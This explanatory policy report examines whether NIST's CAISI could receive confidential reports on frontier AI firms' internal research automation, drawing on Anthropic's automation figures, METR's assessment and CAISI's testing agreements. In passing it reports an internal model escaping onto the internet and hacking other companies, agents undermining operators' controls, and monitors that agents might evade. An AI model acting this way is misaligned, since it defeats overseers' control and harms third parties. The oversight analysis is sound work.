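# NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a Recipient of Confidential Reports on Frontier AI Companies' Internal Research

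## What is CAISI, and why might it receive reports on internal AI research?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small US government office that tests AI models and works with the companies that build them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most writing about the office predates the change and uses the older name. On the office's web page, which carries the new name, NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government for testing and joint research.

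Several proposals would have frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, tell the government how much of their own AI research is now automated and what their models do inside the company. Tests of a finished product cannot show either of these things. A government office would have to receive the reports, and CAISI is one candidate.

### What happens before release

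AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The automation can be slight, as when a programmer accepts a model's suggestion for the next line of code, or extensive, as when a company's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) design an experiment, run it and choose the follow-up.

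Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the company ever releases it. It overlaps heavily with internal AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) observes that developers increasingly deploy highly capable models internally to automate AI R&D, with little outside oversight. But a developer can also use an unreleased model for work other than research, such as legal paperwork, and it can automate research with a model that anyone can buy.

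Outsiders can't learn how a company uses AI in its own research by testing its products. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. At the first, engineers use the model as a typing aid and check every line. At the second, agents run most of the experiments and people read a summary in the morning. A tester who gave both models the same test would get the same results, because the difference is in how the companies work.

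The product on sale may also be the wrong thing to test, because the model a company uses internally can be newer than anything the public has and can run with weaker safeguards. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards to evaluate, so such versions do exist. Testing before release narrows this gap, but it measures what a model can do and doesn't show what the company is using it for.

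*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists indicators that researchers would like to see, including the number and length of the experiments that AI agents run, the share of code that AI writes, error rates, and the kinds of research problems that people hand over to agents. This information is in a company's own records, so the study considers developers best placed to measure it. It also proposes one indicator that an outsider with access to the model could check, which is the share of research engineering tasks that agents complete on tests in the style of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take human experts hours. A high score would show that a model could do much of the research, but outsiders would still have to ask the company whether it is doing so.

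### Why a government would want to know, and why in private

Much of the interest in internal AI research concerns its speed. If AI does a growing share of this research, each better model speeds up the work that produces the next one. Researchers call a rapid version of this feedback loop a "takeoff", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes a monitoring infrastructure for it. Whether the loop would keep accelerating is contested, since experiments still need computing power and time. A government could want figures on the pace of research even while that question is unsettled, because products reach the market after the research that produced them, and an official who watches only releases would notice an acceleration late.

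Accidents are another reason for CAISI to receive reports. A model that does research inside a company may have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of the model's own successor, so a fault can affect systems that a customer's chatbot cannot reach. Federal agencies have begun to treat AI development as aource of risk in itself. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISI published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency for defending computer networks. The practices cover incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, and they recommend notifying the government.

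Someone who reads reports from several companies could make comparisons that no single company can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) advises companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. It advises governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, and its list of promising things to report includes the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight.

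Legal models for this kind of private reporting already exist. Charnock and colleagues wrote their framework partly for the private periodic reports they expect under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of the three makes a US federal agency the recipient.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in several directions among companies, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. A report on internal research would resemble an incident report in that one company would send it to one office. The timing would differ if, as in the state laws, the report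 came on a schedule instead of after an accident. In either case, someone has to designate the office that receives it.

The reports should be confidential because competitors, intruders and foreign governments could exploit their contents. One candidate metric is how a company divides its computing power among its activities, which would show a competitor which research the company is prioritizing. Another is the list of permissions a company gives its AI systems. This list is meant to show how much freedom the systems have, but an intruder could use it to choose which accounts to hijack. A description of a failed safeguard is dangerous until someone repairs the safeguard. A foreign government with its own AI program could use all of this information, and would also benefit from any account of which methods of automating research work.

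*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that the reporting might use industry-wide aggregates, so that no single company's figures stand out. This would help, but less than in an industry with hundreds of firms, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and each can subtract its own number from the total. Aggregates would also be of little use to an official who wanted to know which company had a problem.

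### Three names in three years

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* recounts that the Biden administration established it within NIST in November 2023, under the president's executive order on AI, to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium on responsible development. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in the first week of his second term, but the institute remained in place. Its standing was uncertain for some months, and nobody from the institute attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation.

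On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, although the institute's standards had been voluntary. The press disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the primary role as "more or less the same". FedScoop was closer to right about the daily work, since the office kept writing guidance, making voluntary agreements with companies and evaluating models. But Lutnick shifted the stated purpose of that work toward American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI.

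The third name follows from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had argued at the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

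The order's new term, "SI", covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence: machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters, and "SI developers" in a federal document now means AI developers. The term is easy to misunderstand because researchers have long used "superintelligence" far more narrowly, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every mental task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists still use it that way.

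The order does not mention CAISI, so the date of the center's renaming has to be inferred. NIST generally complied quickly, editing its AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence*, on September 30, the day after Trump signed the order. The name CAISSI had appeared in the press by October 12, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center was therefore most likely renamed in the two weeks after the order. Neighboring bodies were renamed too, as the October guidance on incidents also involved an NSA "Super Intelligence Security Center" and a NIST "SI Consortium". The center's new name also puts "Innovation" before "Standards".

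Little else appears to have changed, judging by the center's task list. SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, reproduced the opening of the list that Commerce issued in June 2025, and NIST's current page matches it almost word for word, apart from replacing "AI" with "SI". The only other visible edit there is to the description of the center's partners on voluntary standards, where "NIST staff" replaces a reference to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The order also leaves CAISI's legal position unchanged. One clause preserves the authority that the law grants to agencies, and another exempts existing contracts from revision, so companies that signed agreements with CAISI under its old name do not need to sign again. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House, which CNA reported on October 12, was a separate decision.

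The order gives the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until November 28, 2026, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to recommend whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a different definition, the reach of any law that relied on the term could change.

### A standards agency among regulators

CAISI answers to NIST, which answers to the secretary of commerce, who answers to the president. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) that NIST's head is also CAISI's acting director, so her description of CAISI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" is loose. CAISI also has a coordinating role within the government. In March slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the hub for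 model testing across agencies and the chair of a task force that includes the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

NIST does not regulate AI companies. Burke compares its role with that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, analyzes and publishes the results, and then sets national safety standards that new cars must meet before they can be sold. NIST can also test AI and publish the results, but its standards are voluntary. The Commerce Department does have a regulator, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That bureau is separate from NIST, although Investing News Network lists it as one of NIST's internal organizations.

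An office does not have to be a regulator to receive reports. Companies might even speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them, but such an office may have no way to make them answer. How much that matters depends on which of three roles CAISI plays. It could accept information that companies volunteer, Congress could require companies to file reports with it, or another agency could collect the reports under its own powers and pass them to CAISI for technical analysis.

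CAISI is an obvious candidate for all three mainly because it already exists and works with the right people. It evaluates unreleased models, other agencies bring it their testing questions, and it has agreements with frontier developers, including ones signed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Most of its other qualifications for handling confidential reports are in doubt. Companies work with CAISI voluntarily, and it is unclear how well it could protect what they send. Its mission includes helping the industry whose risks the reports would describe. It is very small and has lost two directors in 2026. Its staff have also moved closer to the White House. Some observers expect this to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps funding, while others fear it will skew its findings to suit the president or the industry.

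## What would the reports say, and what must their recipient be able to do?

No standard procedure exists for reporting on the models that companies deploy internally, as Charnock and colleagues observe, so the best guide to what an internal research report would contain is what people have proposed. The broadest list is in an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. It has five categories:

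- General AI capabilities and the science behind them. This covers how well a company's internal systems handle long or messy tasks, how much capability a given increase in computing power buys, and how much of recent progress came from more training, better data or better algorithms.
- Capabilities for AI research in particular, such as writing and debugging code, designing chips, proposing and running experiments, and deciding what a research team should do next.
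- The company's own automation activity. Examples are changes in the number of human researchers, the computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI compared with experiments designed by people, how often a person reviews each type of task, and how far the internal models are ahead of the public ones.
- Risk management and incidents, meaning the company's risk framework, what it has done to carry the framework out, and what has gone wrong.
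- Model behavior specifications, which are documents describing the values and norms that a developer trains its model to follow.

A government needs a private report for some of these much more than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) already publish their behavior specifications, and outsiders can learn something about general capabilities by testing products. The need is greater for the company's own automation activity, because federal and state law require very little public disclosure about it, according to the Institute for Progress. State law requires more disclosure about risk management. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers publish frameworks that cover internal models, but the frameworks need not contain anything specific to automated research. The Institute for Progress notes that neither law would have required OpenAI to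 disclose a recent incident in which one of its internal models got onto the open internet and hacked other companies.

Charnock and colleagues' list is narrower and closer to a form someone could fill in. They ask what share of a company's internal inference (the computing used to run models rather than train them) goes to the models it uses for sensitive work, averaged over the month before publication. They ask whether those models typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They also ask whether the company has deliberately tried to get a model to fool its monitors, which uses it prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. Benchmark scores would be due at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

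Most of the literature counts a model as internally deployed only if people outside the company can't use it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, evaluations or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Their definition suits these reports better, because under the common one a company could automate its research with a model it already sells and report nothing.

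The reports would give different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get summaries of what the models do and would learn which family a model belongs to shortly after auditors and regulators did. Where even a summary of computing power would reveal too much, the exact figures would go to outside reviewers under nondisclosure agreements or to regulators in non-public reports. Trusted third parties would see which pipelines the models work in and how much autonomy the models have. These third parties need not be government offices, and the paper's example is a nonprofit.

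### What a recipient would have to ask about one number

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. This is the kind of metric an internal research report would contain, and a recipient could easily misread it.

The number comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no person involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's AI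 R&D was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

Claude can count as leading a project here when a person chooses the task and writes the prompt and Claude does most of the rest. In ordinary English, someone who leads a research project has usually chosen what it is about. The border with AL3 also depends on words like "close" and "most". Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, answers two questions along the way and approves the fix. One rater might call that close direction and another supervision. If a lot of Anthropic's work is near this border, a modest improvement in the model, or a change in how often engineers check in, could move much of it across within months. The rise from under 1% to 26% would then be real but less dramatic than it looks. A recipient could check by asking for the share of work at every level in both months, along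 with some of the tasks that were hard to classify.

Press accounts of the announcement already differ, so an official who relied on them could start with the wrong numbers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Claude "also collaborates" on about 90% of the work, as though this were in addition to the 26% it drives. The 90% includes the 26%, so the "collaborates" level accounts for about two-thirds of the work. Ghaffary also reports that between 6% and 12% of computing resources go to "safety monitoring". According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, those figures cover safety work in general, which received about 6% of the computing power used for AI R&D in one sample week in July, and about 12% when only AI-driven R&D is counted.

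The recipient should also ask what the 26% is a percentage of, because a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of hours. Suppose a team has ten tasks. Claude leads on three that would each take a person an hour, and people lead on seven that each take an eight-hour day. Claude then leads on 30% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only about 5% of the hours. A share of tasks can also rise without AI replacing anyone, because people can give cheap agents hundreds of small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done.

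In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. This is understandable, since reviewing months of work records by hand would be slow, but it means the models rated evidence about themselves, and their ratings could be too high or too low. A recipient should ask whether the same model rated February and August, because changing the rater can itself produce a trend. It should also ask for a sample of tasks that people rated without seeing the model's ratings. If the two sets of ratings mostly agree, that would largely resolve the concern.

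The model's ratings also depend on which records Anthropic gave it. Mint reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. Relying on such records would tend to inflate Claude's share, because an agent's work can leave a lot of them and a conversation at a whiteboard leaves none. But it could also understate Claude's share, because an engineer may run an agent all afternoon and never mention it on Slack. Working out which effect is larger would require access to several kinds of records.

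Comparisons with other companies would be harder still. Anthropic believes that other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But two companies using the same scale could still draw the boundary of "AI R&D" in different places, or keep very different records. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* uses a different kind of measure, a milestone for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That milestone can't be converted into a percentage. Even the share of code that AI writes depends on the counting rule. The Decoder reported that at Anthropic this share is over 80% for production code and over 90% with scripts and experimental code included. If one developer reported by the narrow rule and another by the broad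 one, the second would look more automated even if the two worked identically.

Anthropic's monitoring figures raise similar questions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked each action before it happened. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the month's more than one billion decisions. The low rate alone doesn't show whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses things. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. To find out what the monitoring misses, an outsider would have to read some of the transcripts that don't reach a person or attack the monitors directly. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, of the nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking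 part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What it took to check one company

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has since made a much broader check of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff worked at the company with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speed-up was due to AI, which the 26% figure can't show.

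Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. The researchers METR interviewed described AI mainly as an assistant, and fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving the work.

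Anthropic's employees gave a far higher estimate in informal Slack polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In February, METR (2026) also warned that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable, and recalled its early-2025 experiment, in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. The Institute for Progress says companies should disclose researchers' qualitative impressions, among other things. These impressions are worth having, but a recipient who took them at face value could misjudge the speed-up by a factor of six.

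METR's own estimate depends on which data it uses. Using Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, METR estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An office with internal scores from several companies would be more likely to find out which explanation is right, and this is one of the stronger reasons for sending all the reports to the same place.

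A good reader can also find faults in a report's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and to the framing and granularity of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) then took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. So a competent reader may get a report improved without legal power, at least when the company has invited the review.

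METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. The public version states that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

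The public sentence was technically defensible, because 1.97 is less than two, but it was misleading. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The difference could matter for policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

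### Should companies file privately or publish?

Anthropic's two versions are decent evidence for confidential filing, since the company was franker about its uncertainty in the private one. The redaction of METR's findings is further evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic might show that evidence to a government office that could promise secrecy, as it did to METR.

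ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that an account of what exactly drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, since a company that cared only about its profits would redact the same passages and could give the same safety reason. But the safety reason is serious whether or not Anthropic is sincere. Charnock and colleagues have a related worry that if figures on computing power showed one company shifting its computers toward internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. They also worry that misaligned models could use published details of safeguards to get around them.

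The Institute for Progress generally prefers publication because outside experts could use the information to model and forecast automation, which would improve policy, and other scientists could do better work on safety. Publication would also revive an older norm. OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate computing power and data to a model's capabilities, in 2022. The institute thinks the risk of helping competitors is manageable, because most frontier developers in the United States and China probably already know the general technical facts. It also thinks the public interest in what individual companies are doing to automate research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, and accepts that some particularly sensitive information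 may be suitable only for the government.

However, the institute does not want a law that forces companies to publish automation metrics. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and behavior specifications, and leave the metrics to industry norms and to employees who press their employers to share more. This is a reasonable way to avoid writing immature measures into law. But the institute also wants companies to share a breakdown of what drives their progress, which is close to what Anthropic declined to publish after giving METR unusual access. Norms are unlikely to get such a breakdown out of a company that regards it as a roadmap for its rivals. A confidential report could, so the institute's position is more compatible with confidential filing than it first appears. The institute also discusses favorably a bill that would send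 the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

The best argument against confidentiality is that it reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. Infobae notes that, because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal, and McCandlish concedes that they make METR's work harder to check. With a government recipient, the public would have to trust officials instead. If officials misread a report, or understood it and did nothing about it, nobody outside would know. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on evidence that Anthropic had removed. A public office should have a similar right, and preferably a duty to publish its conclusions.

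Companies' risk frameworks, behavior specifications and headline figures such as the 26% should be public, with enough of the method behind the figures for others to criticize it. The drivers of progress, the details of training pipelines and the unfixed weaknesses in safeguards are better suited to a confidential filing. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division. It leaves the recipient with the material that the fewest other people can check, so the quality of the recipient matters a great deal.

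### Six tests for a recipient

The recipient first needs access to the records underlying a report, the rating method, the unreleased models and the people who use them. Nobody could have answered the questions about the 26% from the announcement alone. The Institute for Progress would obtain some of this access without a report, by placing CAISI staff inside the companies. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', which would be a useful benchmark for a government office's access.

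METR had access by invitation, though, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an outside reviewer. The test of legal power therefore covers whether the recipient can require a report, insist on answers to follow-up questions and penalize false statements. Power over definitions also matters, because reports from different companies are comparable only if someone can make all the companies count in the same way.

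The recipient must be able to keep the reports confidential, both from intruders and from people with a legal right to request government records. A company that doubts the recipient can do this will redact what it sends, as Anthropic redacted METR's report.

The recipient also needs a mandate for public safety, because that is the main reason to collect the reports, and officials tend to spend their time on what their superiors have asked them to do. An office whose job is to help American companies compete could reasonably see 30,000 agents as good news about productivity. An office responsible for public safety would want to know what happened in the 50 transcripts a week that reach a person.

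Technical capacity is easier to quantify. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews. That is about 27 person-weeks for one company. Repeating it every quarter for five developers would occupy ten or eleven people full-time. The requirement could well be lower, since a repeat assessment should take less work than the first, and reading a report takes less work than a full assessment. But METR's staff were specialists who had evaluated models for years, and ten newcomers would not be able to replace them.

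The last test is whether the recipient is independent enough to reach an unwelcome conclusion and can get it to someone able to act on it. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. This would provide a route to decision-makers, but political leaders can more easily pressure an office that is close to them. Such pressure is a real possibility given that President Trump, as Ghaffary reports, has dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". A finding that research is accelerating dangerously would go to his administration.

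How much each test matters depends on CAISI's role. If it accepts voluntary reports, it doesn't need the power to compel them, but confidentiality becomes critical because a company that loses trust can stop reporting. If Congress requires companies to report to CAISI, legal power is essential, and a company's reluctance matters less. If CAISI analyzes reports that another office has collected, it can rely on that office's legal powers and mainly needs technical capacity. It would still need a way to question the company, because otherwise it could receive a number like 26% and be unable to find out what was counted.

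## What do the voluntary testing agreements already let CAISI see?

CAISI already has voluntary testing agreements with five frontier developers, which let it evaluate their models even though the companies have no legal duty to allow this. It could, in principle, use these agreements to ask what is counted in a figure like Anthropic's 26%. Public information about the agreements mostly concerns finished or nearly finished models, with very little about the research that produces them.

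### What the companies signed

The first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 29, 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and reduce the risks.

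Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed twenty months later, on May 5, 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the renegotiation to the commerce secretary's directives for CAISI and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but doesn't list what changed. The wording of the two announcements hints at what did. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to mitigate them, and in 2026 about national security and "the state of international AI competition". But a press release is poor evidence of what an agreement contains, so the testing may have changed less than the wording suggests.

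None of the five texts appears to be public, and the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three newest agreements within weeks of announcing them. Their legal form therefore has to be inferred from public descriptions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the original memoranda as not legally binding. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two older partnerships "ongoing" and said they "reflect updated MOUs", which suggests that they are still non-binding. NIST calls the other three "agreements", which could mean memoranda or contracts.

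If all five agreements are non-binding, a company can give CAISI a model late, give it a weaker version, give it nothing, or leave the agreement, and CAISI has no legal remedy. Even a company that meant to comply would have some discretion, because the developer probably decides whether a new version of a model is "major". The agreements may contain some binding terms, for instance on secrecy, but NIST has not announced any that oblige a company to hand something over.

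A developer that left would still risk straining its relationship with CAISI's parent department, which formally imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. That risk probably helps keep companies in the program. It does less to make them share more, because a company can cooperate in testing and say nothing about its research.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, criticizes the 2024 agreements for not providing for public transparency about the testing and for not including every frontier developer. The May 2026 agreements partly fixed the second problem, but Meta is still not among the five developers.

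### How an evaluation works

NIST's descriptions are detailed enough to reconstruct the main steps of an evaluation, though not how long each one takes.

The developer first gives CAISI access to a model before releasing it. NIST mentions no minimum period for this access, which matters because a team with three days can run existing tests but can't do much to follow up a strange result. The company may also have been using the model internally before CAISI sees it. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for its own research in February, shows it to CAISI in May and releases it in June. CAISI's test would count as a pre-deployment evaluation, although the company would already have been using the model for research for three months.

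Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets it run some tests that a customer couldn't. If a tester asks a public chatbot to write code that exploits a flaw in a hospital's software, the chatbot will normally refuse, and the tester will learn almost nothing about whether it is able to write the code. With the safeguards off, the tester can see whether the code works. The result is relevant to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, and to internal deployment, where safeguards can also be weaker. NIST doesn't say in what share of evaluations CAISI got such a version.

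CAISI then tests the model, alone or with other agencies. According to the official task list on NIST's page about the center, it should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Automated research isn't listed, but "such as" leaves room for other subjects, and a test of how well a model does machine-learning research would fit if CAISI considered it a national security risk.

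Under the same task list, CAISI leads *unclassified* evaluations, while the May announcement describes agreements that support testing in classified environments. The two are compatible if other agencies lead the classified part. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the right answer may be a secret that few people at NIST are cleared to see. An official from a weapons laboratory or intelligence agency could write and grade that test.

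CAISI brings such officials in through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that it chairs. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they regularly provide feedback through the taskforce. NIST doesn't specify whether that feedback goes to CAISI, to the developer or to both. The taskforce would be useful to a future recipient of internal research reports, since a report on automated research might raise a question about chip design or network intrusion that someone at another agency could answer quickly. It also means that other agencies may see what a company shows CAISI.

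The last step is feedback to the developer. In 2024 the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. In 2026 NIST uses the phrase "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides what to do with the advice. CAISI can test a model again after its release, which in principle would let it check whether the company fixed a problem.

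### More than 40 evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements for nearly all of that time, so if the total covers those two alone, CAISI tested something from each about once a month. That seems like a lot for major new models, so the total probably includes repeated tests of the same model, minor versions, or models from other developers.

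NIST has published no list that would settle this. The total also does not separate a day of automated cyber tests from a two-month study, or show how often CAISI found a problem the company had missed and how often the company then changed anything. It is decent evidence that the arrangement is active and that companies keep coming back.

The unreleased models in the total are the most relevant to internal research, but it is unclear from NIST's sentence whether developers were about to release them or were keeping some for their own use. Most were probably about to be released, because the 2024 memoranda tie access to public release, and testing those models was ordinary pre-deployment work. But if a developer was keeping one for its own use, then a company has already voluntarily shown CAISI the kind of model that internal research reports would describe.

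CAISI's published assessments don't help much with this question. Axios mentions an assessment of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, and in late November 2026 the center's page listed another, of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test it without the developer's consent. Such assessments are some evidence of the center's technical ability, but not of what American companies show it in private.

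Even this source now provides little new information. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. However, unless CAISI had GLM-5.2 early, it finished its assessment of that model after June 16, so the halt either came late in the month or allowed some work on Chinese models.

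### Who gets the credit

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, its risks and the tests run on it. These cards are another place to look for signs of CAISI's work. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none that CAISI found.

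This contrast is striking because all three models are American and CAISI has agreements with both developers. The obvious explanation is that the UK institute, which has far more money and staff, does better or at least more extensive work. Transformer leans toward this explanation and adds that the UK institute routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss.

But a missing credit is weaker evidence than it looks. By Transformer's own account, CAISI seems to have tested the restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline, so CAISI can test a model without being credited with a finding in the model's card. That test may have come too late for the card. Some of CAISI's findings could also be classified, and a company couldn't publish those. The two institutes have also agreed to share research and testing, so a finding credited to the British institute may draw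 on American work, or vice versa.

The evidence from 2025 is more favorable to CAISI. In September of that year, NIST (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had each published an account of "concrete security improvements" they had made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations. NIST has an interest in praising its own center, but the companies published these accounts on their own websites, where anyone could compare them with NIST's description. The work shows that the feedback step has led two companies to change their systems, but not what CAISI would have found alone, because it again worked in partnership with the UK institute.

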